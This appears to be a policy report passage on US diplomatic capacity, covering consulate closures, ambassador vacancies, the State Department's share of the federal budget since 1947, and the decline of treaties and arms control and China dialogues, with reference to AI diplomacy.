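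The five posts employed a total of six Americans and 73 local staff, according to figures in ABC News' *Trump administration to close 5 smaller US consulates* (2026). Winnipeg and Douala had no American staff. The department expected to save about $4.4 million a year. That would do little to relieve fiscal pressure, though an expert quoted by Shen in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times sees the closures as a sign of it.

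The department was also spending millions of dollars to reopen embassies. It had reopened the one in Caracas by August 2026 and planned to reopen those in Damascus and Tripoli.

If all six closures went ahead and nothing else changed, the comparable total would fall from 263 to 258, still 16 more than in 1990. The total would fall by only five because the Douala branch was never in the 263, while the Winnipeg office legally counts as a consulate. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), published in December, still refers to "more than 260 diplomatic posts".

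### Nearly half of ambassadorships are vacant

According to association figures cited in *America's Diplomats* (The Steady State and Cekuta, 2026), 93 of 196 American ambassadorships were vacant on 27 October 2026. The 196 include ambassadorships to international bodies, several of them at the United Nations. A few vacancies are not the result of neglect, such as those in Burma, Eritrea and Syria, with which the United States does not currently exchange ambassadors.

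Even so, the ambassador vacancy rate is very high by recent standards. In mid-2026, 54.9 percent of ambassadorships were vacant, compared with 28.9 percent at the same point under President Biden and 21.8 percent in Trump's first term, according to Ballotpedia's *Second Trump administration has seen historically high ambassador vacancies and political appointments*.

A mass recall caused much of the increase in vacancies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that in December 2025 the administration told the heads of embassies in at least 29 countries that their tenures would end in January. All had taken up their posts under Biden. They could return to Washington for other jobs, so the recall emptied embassies' top posts without necessarily reducing the number of diplomats. Vacancies rose from about 80 to at least 110, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

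The number of vacancies has since fallen somewhat. On 30 September 2026 the Senate confirmed ten career diplomats as ambassadors. *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors* (Hense, 2026) lists them by country. The confirmations left 92 vacancies, according to *The surreal reality of Trump's diplomats* (2026), an AlterNet article by a former ambassador.

Alexander Gray, a former official in the first Trump White House, partly blames the vacancies on the Senate's slow procedures and on senators who block nominees over unrelated disputes. Senate delays can explain only a minority of the vacancies. Of the 107 in Ballotpedia's mid-2026 count, 34 had a nominee waiting for the Senate, and the president had not nominated anyone for the other 73.

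An embassy without an ambassador stays open under a chargé d'affaires, usually a career diplomat. Former officials disagree about how much the lack of an ambassador matters. Dan Shapiro, ambassador to Israel under President Obama, argues that ambassadors have better access to foreign leaders and know more about how those leaders make decisions. Jason Greenblatt, a Middle East envoy in Trump's first term, thinks that trusted relationships with the president and his team matter more in that region than having an ambassador.

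Greenblatt's argument works best for the few subjects a president follows personally. A president's friend is unlikely to spend much time on a draft AI regulation in a foreign ministry, but an ambassador might.

### Open posts with missing people

A post can also stay open while its staff shrinks. The Stimson Center checked for this in Asia by comparing the positions in the State Department's budget requests for 2011 and 2024, a period when three administrations promised the region more attention. Requested positions for Americans rose by 10,335 across the department, but the two bureaus that cover most of Asia and the Pacific together gained only 112. Their combined total of 1,587 was still below the 1,620 in the bureau for Europe.

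The end of the war in Afghanistan distorts this comparison, because the embassy in Kabul had been very large. India is a clearer case. The United States had the same five posts there in both requests, but six fewer American positions, and positions for local staff at the New Delhi embassy fell from 182 to 80. A count of posts would miss these cuts, and would show growth once the department opened its planned consulates in Ahmedabad and in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry. In Indonesia, by contrast, the embassy in Jakarta grew from 45 American positions to 63.

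These figures are better evidence of the department's priorities than of how many people worked at each post. The department's American staff grew by only about 3,000 between 2012 and 2024, so many of the 10,335 extra positions must have been empty or resulted from changes in what the tables covered. The tables may also leave out some people, since they show two American positions in Medan while the 2026 closure notice listed four.

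The study also reports that New Delhi had no American ambassador for nearly six years of the past decade. That figure is too high because it leaves out Richard Verma's term, from early 2015 to January 2017. The real figure is nearer four years, including the 841 days before Eric Garcetti took over in 2023. The Senate took 20 months to confirm Garcetti, partly because of disputes largely unrelated to India.

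The two governments still worked together on technology during that gap. In January 2023, their national security advisers launched an initiative on critical technologies, including AI. Senior officials in Washington can start such a project without an ambassador, but someone at the embassy has to keep it going.

In the American Foreign Service Association's 2026 survey, 72 percent of respondents said staff shortages had increased their workload, up from 61 percent a year earlier. Only 1,061 people replied, about half as many as in 2025, so some of the increase may reflect who chose to answer.

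### Where AI diplomacy happens

Most AI diplomacy takes place in a few cities. The table lists ten of them and shows whether the United States had an ambassador in each on 19 May 2026, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Ambassador Tracker* (2026).

| Place | Why it matters for AI | Ambassador in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Capital of the main rival in frontier AI | Yes |
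| Brussels (EU) | EU rules bind American AI companies | Yes |
| New York (UN) | General Assembly debates and votes | Yes |
| Geneva (UN) | UN talks on technology and weapons | No |
| Paris (OECD) | International AI principles | No |
| London | Government institute that tests frontier models | Yes |
| New Delhi | Large market and host of the 2026 AI summit | Yes |
| Tokyo | Ally that makes chipmaking equipment | Yes |
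| Seoul | Ally that makes memory chips | No |
| Abu Dhabi | Major buyer of AI chips | No |

Six of the ten cities had an ambassador, compared with 44 percent of all ambassadorships filled on that date. The share depends on which cities are included, and adding Berlin and Riyadh, where the posts were vacant, would lower it to half. Nominees for Geneva and Seoul were already before the Senate.

The United States has offices in all ten places, and none of the closures announced in 2026 affects them. A shortage of posts therefore cannot explain why so few American officials negotiate about AI.

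A wide network could still matter for AI in other ways, such as winning votes in the United Nations General Assembly. Every member has one vote there, so a resolution on AI needs support from many countries that build no frontier models. According to a Semafor report quoted in beSpacific's *US has left more than 40 African nations without a Senate-confirmed ambassador*, 41 African countries had no confirmed American ambassador in July 2026. Seven of the ten diplomats confirmed in September were for African countries, which would lower the number to 34 if no other ambassadors left. Assembly resolutions on AI are not legally binding, though, so losing votes would reduce American influence more than American legal rights.

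The second reason is that governments in developing countries are deciding which AI systems to use in their schools, clinics and tax offices, and American and Chinese companies both want the business. Embassy staff can hear about a planned purchase early and explain American rules on chips and data. Companies can also send their own salespeople, so the embassy probably matters most where the market is too small to justify sending them.

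The American Foreign Service Association's *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026) says that diplomats rely on relationships with foreign officials when they seek common ground on AI. In its survey, 65 percent of respondents said that changes since January 2025 had harmed such relationships. These respondents were unhappy with the changes, and their answers concern diplomacy in general. If they are right, working relationships have suffered at embassies that remain open, which a count of posts would not show.

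## What share of the federal budget goes to diplomacy?

The State Department's operating budget is about $9.8 billion a year, or 14 cents of every $100 the federal government spends. The familiar figure of one percent covers all spending on international affairs, most of which is foreign aid. That larger share has fallen since the Cold War, mainly because aid shrank and the rest of the budget grew, while spending on the State Department rose faster than prices.

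### What function 150 contains

The federal budget sorts spending into numbered categories called functions, and international affairs is function 150. According to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the national debt, the two largest parts of function 150 are development and humanitarian aid, and security aid, which strengthens the armed forces and police of friendly countries. The rest covers the conduct of foreign affairs, information and cultural exchange, and international financial programmes.

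The table breaks down the $51.4 billion that Congress approved for fiscal 2026, using account figures from the Congressional Research Service. (A fiscal year starts on 1 October and carries the number of the year in which it ends.)

| Part of function 150, fiscal 2026 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Health, humanitarian and economic aid | 23.4 | 45% |
| Security aid | 8.9 | 17% |
| State Department operations, except security | 5.6 | 11% |
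| Protection of staff and posts | 3.8 | 7% |
| Dues to the UN and other bodies, and peacekeeping | 2.6 | 5% |
| Embassy construction and maintenance | 2.0 | 4% |
| Development banks and other multilateral funds | 1.9 | 4% |
| Food aid | 1.4 | 3% |
| Everything else, minus cancelled funds | 1.8 | 4% |

The two rows for State Department operations and protection add up to $9.4 billion, the department's main operating account. The White House's *Table 12-10. Baseline Net Budget Authority By Function, Category, and Program* (2026) has a slightly broader line for "State Department operations", which is $9.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026. Function 150 is more than five times that $9.8 billion, and about nine times the $5.6 billion left after security.

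Even the $5.6 billion covers much more than negotiation. About $4 billion of it pays for salaries and training, for management staff as well as diplomats. It also excludes the $5.5 billion in consular fees that the department expected to spend in 2026, mostly on visas and passports. Most of that money never passes through the annual budget process.

### The share since 1947

The White House Office of Management and Budget publishes data on federal spending by function going back to 1940. The table combines figures from that series, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*, with recent totals from the U.S. Treasury's *Outlays by Function*.

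| Fiscal years | International affairs, share of spending | Defence, share of spending | Defence spending per $1 of international affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–49 | 15.9% | 34.0% | $2 |
| 1950s | 4.2% | 59.5% | $14 |
| 1960s | 3.7% | 46.4% | $12 |
| 1970s | 1.8% | 27.6% | $15 |
| 1980s | 1.4% | 26.2% | $18 |
| 1990–96 | 1.1% | 20.0% | $18 |
| 2024–25 | 0.7% | 13.0% | $18 |

More than nine-tenths of the fall in diplomacy's share of the federal budget since the late 1940s had happened by the 1970s. The share has kept falling since the Cold War, but from a level already close to one percent.

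Other published shares differ from these because they measure different things. *International Affairs Budget Trends, FY1980-FY2000* (Nowels 2000), a Congressional Research Service report, gives an average of 1.57 percent of budget authority for 1980 to 2000. Budget authority is the permission Congress gives agencies to commit money. The table above uses outlays, the money that leaves the Treasury, sometimes years later.

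There are also two totals for 2025. The Peterson Foundation puts international affairs at $61 billion, about 1 percent of all spending and 3 percent of discretionary spending, the part that Congress sets each year. The Treasury reports $45.2 billion, or 0.64 percent of all spending, and the Reason Foundation gives the same total from the budget office's newest tables. The Peterson figure covers only discretionary programmes. The Treasury's also includes other international affairs accounts, where receipts, such as loan repayments and foreign governments' payments for American weapons, count as negative spending. That probably explains most of the gap. There was a similar gap in 1989, when discretionary spending on international affairs was $16.6 billion but the total was $9.6 billion.

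### The early shares mostly measure aid

The highest share in the table is 16.8 percent, in fiscal 1947, when the United States was lending heavily to Britain and paying for relief in countries wrecked by World War II. The Marshall Plan, which gave Western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild, began the following year and kept the share high until the early 1950s.

Diplomats can have accounted for very little of the $4.7 billion that the United States spent on international affairs in 1950. The State Department had 16,319 American employees that year. Even if each had cost $10,000 a year, roughly three times an ordinary wage at the time, together they would have cost $163 million, or about 3.5 percent of the total.

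Staff numbers also did not closely follow aid spending. Spending on international affairs fell by two-thirds between 1950 and 1954 as the Marshall Plan ended, while the State Department's overseas staff fell by only a fifth over the whole decade. During the 1960s, spending rose by 45 percent but overseas staff fell by 5 percent.

Foreign aid also distorts comparisons with the later Cold War. Nowels attributes the growth in funding in the early 1980s largely to security aid for Central America, Pakistan and countries that hosted American bases. In 1985, funding rose another 34 percent after adjusting for inflation, when Congress added $2.25 billion for Israel, Egypt and Jordan and about $1 billion for famine relief in Africa. A comparison that starts in 1985 will therefore show a steep decline, regardless of how funding for American embassies changed.

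### How a share can fall while spending rises

In fiscal 1990 the government spent $13.8 billion on international affairs, or 1.10 percent of its $1,253 billion total. In fiscal 2025 it spent $45.2 billion out of $7,010 billion, or 0.64 percent, so the share fell by about two-fifths.

Consumer prices rose to about two and a half times their 1990 level over the same period, so the $13.8 billion of 1990 was worth about $34 billion in 2025 money. Real spending rose by nearly a third. Discretionary spending alone rose by almost the same percentage in real terms.

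The share fell because other programmes grew faster. Social Security pensions grew from $249 billion to $1,581 billion, Medicare from $98 billion to $997 billion, other health programmes from $58 billion to $979 billion, and interest on the debt from $184 billion to $970 billion. Together, these four grew from 47 to 65 percent of the budget. If spending on them had risen only with inflation and nothing else had changed, international affairs would have made up 1.14 percent of the 2025 budget, slightly more than in 1990.

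Programmes other than pensions and health care can also push the share down. Between 1997 and 2005, international affairs funding rose by two-thirds after inflation, but its share of discretionary funding, which excludes pensions, slipped from 3.59 to 3.37 percent. Nowels (2006), in *Foreign Policy Budget Trends*, attributes the fall to spending on defence, homeland security and relief after Hurricane Katrina.

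The share of the federal budget spent on international affairs shows how large a burden it places on taxpayers compared with other spending. It is a poor guide to diplomatic capacity, because the share can fall when pension spending grows, which does not change how many negotiators the country needs.

The inflation-adjusted figures in Nowels's earlier report separate aid from diplomacy. "Conduct of foreign affairs" in the table is mainly spending on State Department operations, embassy buildings and dues to international bodies.

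| Fiscal year | Function 150, share of budget authority | Function 150, billions of 2000 dollars | Conduct of foreign affairs, billions of 2000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.92% | 25.5 | 2.6 |
| 1985 | 2.34% | 36.1 | 3.6 |
| 1990 | 1.56% | 25.3 | 3.6 |
| 1994 | 1.36% | 23.4 | 5.0 |
| 1998 | 1.12% | 19.8 | 3.9 |
| 2000 | 1.29% | 23.3 | 4.9 |

Diplomacy's share of the federal budget fell by a third between 1980 and 2000, while real funding for the conduct of foreign affairs nearly doubled. Some of the increase paid for new embassies in the former Soviet Union, but much of it went to embassy security and United Nations peacekeeping.

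Congress cut funding for diplomacy in the mid-1990s, when legislators wanted to reduce the deficit and collect a "peace dividend". Funding for the conduct of foreign affairs fell by 23 percent between 1994 and 1998, but about three-quarters of that cut fell on payments to the United Nations and other international bodies. Funding for the State Department's own accounts fell by 17 percent from 1993 to 1996 and then stayed roughly level for two years. A cut of that size could easily have caused the low hiring that personnel officials later complained about.

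The fall in diplomatic funding was still much smaller than some well-known claims suggest. Nowels's figures show the State Department's funding falling by 25 percent from 1986 to 1996, half the fall that the department's historian claimed. Even that fall looks larger because it is measured from a peak year, when Congress had just paid for stronger embassies. Inside Story's claim that international affairs funding fell by almost half between 1985 and 2000 matches the fall in its share of the federal budget, which was 45 percent. The amount of funding fell by 36 percent, and nearly all of that reduction was in aid.

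The years after 1990 best show whether the United States neglected diplomacy once the Soviet threat had gone. According to Nowels's later report, foreign aid fell by 31 percent after inflation between 1990 and 1997. Funding for the State Department and public diplomacy barely changed, going from about $6.1 billion to $6.2 billion in 2006 dollars. The 1997 figure slightly overstates the department's funding relative to 1990 because it includes visa and other fees that the 1990 figure leaves out. Funding then rose to $10.6 billion by 2006, helped by Colin Powell's campaign for more staff and better technology.

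In 1990 the State Department's own accounts and the Information Agency's salaries and exchange programmes came to about $2.8 billion, or $7 billion in 2025 prices. The equivalent accounts received $12.4 billion in 2025, about three-quarters more. Much of the increase went to security and embassy buildings, which received $5.8 billion in 2025. The remaining $6.6 billion is slightly less than the 1990 total, but that total also included guards and buildings, and fees now pay for consular work that ordinary appropriations once largely covered. Funding for the department's other work has probably kept up with prices, but it has grown much less than the total.

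### What presidents request and what Congress enacts

Congress does not have to follow the president's budget request. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $31.1 billion for the State Department, foreign aid and related programmes, 41 percent less than the year before. It also asked Congress to cancel $22.3 billion of earlier funding, which would have brought the net cut to 83 percent.

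Congress cut the total by 3.5 percent. After a government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 and two and a half months of stopgap funding, the president signed a full-year law on 3 February 2026. It provides $50.07 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2026). The part of the law that pays for the State Department, UN dues and broadcasting received $16.6 billion, almost exactly the same as in 2025. (Function 150 comes to slightly more than $50.07 billion, mainly because it also counts food aid from the agriculture budget.)

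The administration again asked for a large cut for fiscal 2027. The House passed a bill with a much smaller cut on 15 July 2026, and by mid-October the Senate had not produced its own version. A stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September keeps most funding at 2026 levels until 11 December.

| Fiscal year | Function 150, $ billion | State operations except security, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
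| 2025, enacted | 53.4 | 5.60 |
| 2026, enacted | 51.4 | 5.60 |
| 2027, president's request | 35.2 | 5.23 |
| 2027, House bill | 48.1 | 5.60 |

As the last column shows, the administration wants to cut function 150 by 32 percent but leave the State Department's main operating account almost unchanged. Most of the cut would come from reducing aid and ending nearly all payments to the United Nations. Within the operating account, security funding would rise 10 percent and funding for everything else would fall nearly 7 percent, partly because the department has already cut jobs.

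Congress gave the non-security part $5,599.4 million in both 2025 and 2026, and the House bill would give it the same amount again. Because pay and rents go up every year, a frozen budget slowly buys less.

Money that Congress approves can also go unspent. A 2025 law cancelled $7.9 billion already approved for foreign affairs, and actual spending in that budget category fell by a fifth that year.

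### The comparison with defence

In a well-known speech at Kansas State University in November 2007, Defence Secretary Robert Gates criticised the gap between military and diplomatic budgets. He said the Pentagon's budget was nearly half a trillion dollars, not counting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the foreign affairs request was $36 billion, less than the Pentagon spent on health care. He added that the country had about 6,600 Foreign Service officers, fewer than the number of people needed for one aircraft carrier strike group.

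Gates was asking for money for other departments, so his argument is hard to dismiss as self-interest. But the $36 billion included foreign aid, and he wanted more spending on reconstruction and development as well as diplomacy. So the speech is weaker evidence of a shortage of negotiators than people who quote it tend to assume.

The United States budgets far more for defence than for diplomacy, though the ratio depends on what counts as diplomacy. The White House's *Table 15-1. Policy Net Budget Authority By Function, Category, and Program* (2026) puts national defence at $933 billion in fiscal 2026. That is 18 times the international affairs budget (function 150), 96 times State Department operations, and 167 times those operations excluding security. For 2027 the administration wants $1,541 billion for defence, and the increase would be nearly 12 times the 2026 international affairs budget.

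These figures show the government's priorities and that the country could afford more diplomacy. The government spent about $18 on defence for every dollar of international affairs in the 1980s and about the same in 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not show that diplomacy has lost funding relative to defence since the Cold War. That would change if Congress approved the 2027 requests.

The ratio of diplomatic to military spending doesn't show how much diplomacy is enough, because the two have different needs. Armed forces buy ships, aircraft and fuel, while diplomats mostly need salaries, offices and guards. A good arms control team might cost less than one fighter jet, and raising its budget to the price of a submarine would not improve the treaty.

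The division of work between the State and Defense budgets also changes. In 2005 Congress gave the Defense Department $7 billion to train and equip Iraqi and Afghan forces, work that State Department accounts had previously funded.

Gates's case is strongest when it rests on the argument that if an extra billion dollars would achieve more at the State Department than at the Pentagon, moving it makes sense whatever the current ratio is. But whether it would achieve more depends on what the department would do with the money. One percent of the 2026 defence budget would nearly double State Department operations, but the department could still assign none of the new staff to AI.

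## Have official talks declined since the Cold War?

Official talks have declined by several measures, but only long after the Cold War ended. The United States signed more treaties in the 1990s than in any decade of the Cold War, and by the mid-2010s Chinese officials counted more than 90 regular dialogues with the United States. Treaties then became rare, most of the China dialogues lapsed after 2017, and nuclear talks with Russia broke off in 2022. In most of these cases a president, the Senate or the other government chose to stop, and a shortage of diplomats explains few of them.

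### Treaties and executive agreements

A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty. Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law as a treaty does. Congress has often authorised these agreements in advance, in laws on subjects such as foreign aid and agriculture.

The table gives annual averages. The figures up to 1999 come from *Senate Prints 106-71*, a study of treaty-making that congressional researchers prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. For the two presidents after that, Hathaway's *The Death of Article II Treaties?* gives the number of treaties they sent to the Senate.

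| Period | Treaties per year | Executive agreements per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 14 signed | 223 |
| 1960s | 11 signed | 232 |
| 1970s | 17 signed | 304 |
| 1980s | 17 signed | 352 |
| 1990s | 25 signed | 286 |
| 2001–09 (Bush) | more than 12 sent to the Senate | – |
| 2009–17 (Obama) | 5 sent to the Senate | – |
| Oct 2023 – March 2025 | – | 149 |

The Senate approved most of George W. Bush's treaties, but only 15 of Obama's 38 while he was in office and six more afterwards. By the start of his third year in office, Trump had sent the Senate one treaty, an amendment to a fisheries agreement. The newest entry in *Treaties*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's online list, is a legal assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates. The last action on it was six days before Trump returned to office. If the list was complete in August 2026, Trump had sent the Senate no treaties in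 the first year and a half of his second term.

Hathaway writes that the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999. That average is too high, because it comes from a table of treaties the United States had signed, including some the Senate never approved. But this error can't explain a fall from 25 a year to five.

Executive agreements, which presidents make without sending them to the Senate as treaties, made up 95 percent of US international agreements both between 1950 and 1989 and in the Bush and Obama years. Roll Call's *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most* (2022) takes the later figure from a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Peake and presents it as part of the Senate's loss of power. But executive agreements had overtaken treaties by the mid-1920s, according to the political science site Good Authority.

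Executive agreements also seem to have become rarer. The State Department reported 311 agreements and other instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, according to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026). Hollis's *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) notes that 88 of these were non-binding. That leaves 223 binding agreements in 18 months, or about 149 a year, less than half the average of the 1980s.

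Some of this fall comes from changes in counting. GAO left out classified agreements and relied on what agencies chose to report, while the older totals include many routine deals on farm commodities that the State Department stopped reporting around 1991. Adding non-binding instruments brings the recent total to 207 a year, still well below the 1980s total, even though nobody counted such instruments then. The law also exempts non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the true number is higher, though it would have to be much higher to close the gap.

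These totals count a landmark arms treaty the same as a deal on aviation or patents. In 1972, the first US-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons added one treaty and one executive agreement to the year's count of 307.

### Arms control talks with Moscow

American and Soviet delegations negotiated over long-range nuclear weapons in most years between 1969 and 1991. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran from 1969 to 1979, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) from 1982 to 1991. Three years passed between the signing of the second SALT treaty and the first START talks, and the Soviets stayed away from the talks for more than a year after new American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983.

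The last treaty in this series, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In late 2020, Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused. Biden and Putin then extended the treaty for five years, but Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The two countries also met three times under Biden for a separate "strategic stability dialogue", which Washington broke off over the invasion of Ukraine.

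New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea". The United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Trump said experts should work on a better treaty instead. That month, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) noted that, for the first time in many decades, the United States and Russia had neither binding limits nor active negotiations.

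In October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said Russia and the United States still had no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the margins of other events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026). A month later Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The value of this promise to talk depends on whether delegations start to meet.

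### The agency behind the talks

During the Cold War, a small separate agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), did much of the preparation for these negotiations. Congress created it in 1961 at President Kennedy's request and made its director the president's main adviser on arms control. In its last years the agency had about 250 staff and a budget of roughly $40 million, less than a hundredth of what the State Department spent. Its staff included physicists, weapons analysts and lawyers, many of whom worked on the same problems for decades.

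Almost all of ACDA's staff worked in Washington. GAO's *Overseas Presence* (1994) lists ACDA among more than a dozen minor agencies that together had only 298 American positions at posts abroad. ACDA's negotiators travelled abroad for sessions that lasted weeks or months.

Before each round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), analysts from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department worked out how a proposed limit would affect each side's forces and whether American satellites could detect cheating. A White House committee reviewed their results, and the president issued written instructions. The delegation met the Soviets alternately in Helsinki and Vienna from November 1969 to May 1972. Gerard Smith led it while also running ACDA, and its members included the physicist Harold Brown and representatives of the State Department,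 the Pentagon and the military. Between formal sessions, the delegates talked in small groups and cabled home notes of what they had heard, and a "backstopping" group there drafted replies and new guidance.

The subject was highly technical. One worry was that a large radar built for another purpose could secretly guide anti-missile weapons. The negotiators needed a definition of "large" that both sides could check. They chose the radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, with a threshold of three million. Even a well-briefed generalist would have struggled to work out whether a Soviet counter-offer of five million was harmless.

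The Soviet side also learned about its own forces from the talks. A Soviet general once took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of Soviet civilians, who weren't supposed to know about them.

After 1972 a permanent US-Soviet commission met at least twice a year to deal with complaints about compliance. It kept meeting between the main negotiations.

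ACDA was never as secure or powerful as this description may suggest. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, settled some of the central SALT questions privately with the Soviet ambassador, and Smith's delegation found out later. After the 1972 agreements, which some senators thought gave too much away, Nixon replaced much of ACDA's leadership and cut its budget by about a third.

In 1997 President Clinton agreed to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department, as Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had long demanded. The merger took effect in April 1999. Most of the staff moved to State Department bureaus under a new under secretary, but the government no longer had an agency head whose only job was to argue for arms control.

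The United States still had enough expertise to negotiate New START in about a year, from 2009 to 2010, with Assistant Secretary of State Rose Gottemoeller leading the delegation. The State Department lost expertise gradually. In 2005 it merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, and several long-serving specialists left. The layoffs of July 2025 included officials with expertise in arms control, according to *At war with diplomacy* (Conley Tyler and Hamblin, 2025). Much of the government's technical knowledge of nuclear weapons has always been in the Energy Department's laboratories. Scientists from those laboratories could help with a new negotiation, but few of them have ever taken part in talks with a Russian delegation.

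### Dialogues with China

Regular US talks with China grew after the Cold War. The two countries had no diplomatic relations until 1979. From 1955 to 1970 their ambassadors met 136 times, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. The two governments had almost no other regular channel in those years.

The Bush administration began a Senior Dialogue in 2005 and a Strategic Economic Dialogue in 2006. In 2009, Obama combined them into a yearly meeting of cabinet officials, with many working groups below it. The count of more than 90 dialogues, on subjects from counterterrorism to fisheries, comes from this period.

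In 2017 the first Trump administration replaced the yearly meeting with four new dialogues, none of which met after 2018. American officials had come to believe that China used such talks to put off concessions. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended eight more channels, three of them military. The two governments then rebuilt part of the network, and by November 2024 China counted more than 20 restored or new channels.

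These figures come from officials who had reasons to make the relationship look busy, and a dialogue that met once a year to exchange prepared statements counts as much as a useful one. Even so, a fall from more than 90 dialogues to about 20 is too large to dismiss.

The talks rarely covered nuclear weapons. The United States and China last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 officials met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association. The Treasury Secretary proposed the most prominent new channel in 2026, which concerns AI.

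### Leaving international bodies

The United States rarely left international organisations during the Cold War. It left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and returned in 1980, and it left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 1984. It rejoined UNESCO in 2003, left in 2018, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. Membership of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement has also depended on which party won the last election.

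In January 2026, the Trump administration went much further. On a single day it announced that it was withdrawing from more than 60 international agreements and organisations, which it called "anti-American, useless, and wasteful", according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026). The best known of these was the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992.

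Many of the organisations were minor, such as a forum of European highway research laboratories and a study group on lead and zinc, so the number makes the break look bigger than it was. But officials from many countries discussed digital policy in two others, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Freedom Online Coalition.

The United States remains in the UN itself, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It has also joined a new body, the Board of Peace, through an executive agreement. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate consents or Congress passes a new law. Marco Rubio, then a senator, was one of the sponsors.

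### Why talks declined

Treaty-making boomed in the 1990s, and the nuclear talks collapsed during the worst hostility in decades. This is almost the opposite of the pattern we would expect if talks had declined because the Soviet threat disappeared, which is a fall in the 1990s and a recovery as rivalry with Russia and China returned. The end of the Cold War may have had a slower effect, by making it politically safe to close the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and let its specialists retire. Another explanation for some of the missing treaties, which Hathaway mentions, is that the United States already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the countries it wants them with.

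Senate opposition explains the shortage of treaties better. Because 67 votes are hard to find, most recent treaties have passed by unanimous consent, which lets a single senator block them. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people fell six votes short, although a Republican administration had negotiated it and Bob Dole, a former Republican Senate leader, came to the chamber to support it.

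Treaties stalled in the Senate before today's polarisation. The Senate never voted on the second SALT treaty, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has been pending there since 1971.

Avoiding the Senate makes an agreement easier to reach but easier to abandon. In 2018 Trump left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Obama had never submitted as a treaty. Rubio told Roll Call in 2022 that such agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president". A foreign government that believes this will offer less in return for an American promise. But Senate approval gives only limited protection, since presidents of both parties have withdrawn from ratified treaties on their own authority.

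Presidents have also preferred to negotiate through summits and personal envoys. In 2025 Steve Witkoff, a friend of Trump's from the property business with no diplomatic background, was the leading American negotiator on several conflicts. This approach appeals to the other side because an envoy who can phone the president has more authority than an assistant secretary. Kissinger also held private talks, but in 1971 a full delegation and its analysts were there to turn a private understanding into a text with radar thresholds. Summits without that support tend to produce statements like the one from Shenzhen.

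A fourth explanation is that foreign policy has spread across the government, leaving the State Department with less of it. That could just as well mean that official talks continue at other agencies.

### Did diplomacy move to other agencies and other forms?

Those who think diplomacy has moved rather than declined can point to a lot of activity outside the State Department and outside treaties. Treaties became less common, but the United States still made dozens of binding agreements a year, according to Just Security's *Executive Agreements*. At least 19 agencies, including NASA and the departments of Energy, Justice, Defense and the Treasury, concluded agreements or non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. That count includes only those that the State Department reported late.

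Staffing abroad supports this view less strongly than it first appears to. Between 1984 and 1994 the State Department's American positions at posts rose by less than 1 percent, from 7,119 to 7,168, while the Justice Department's nearly doubled, from 453 to 881. The State Department's share of the total fell from 45 to 38 percent, but most of that fall comes from the Defense Department, whose staff the earlier figures probably undercounted. Without Defense, the State Department's share fell only from 62 to 59 percent. And the Justice Department's staff abroad, from agencies like the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, mostly work with foreign police.

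The argument fits the evidence on agreements up to the 1990s, when the number of executive agreements was far above its 1950s level. It fits the later evidence less well, unless there are many more unreported agreements than the official figures suggest. Some agreements may be unreported, as Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, writes that the second Trump administration has repeatedly ignored the reporting law. Non-binding instruments have also become important, including the June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran and an understanding on military AI.

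It also fits the talks with China, where the Treasury now leads on several subjects that diplomats once handled. But the Treasury's talks have not replaced dozens of lapsed dialogues on other matters.

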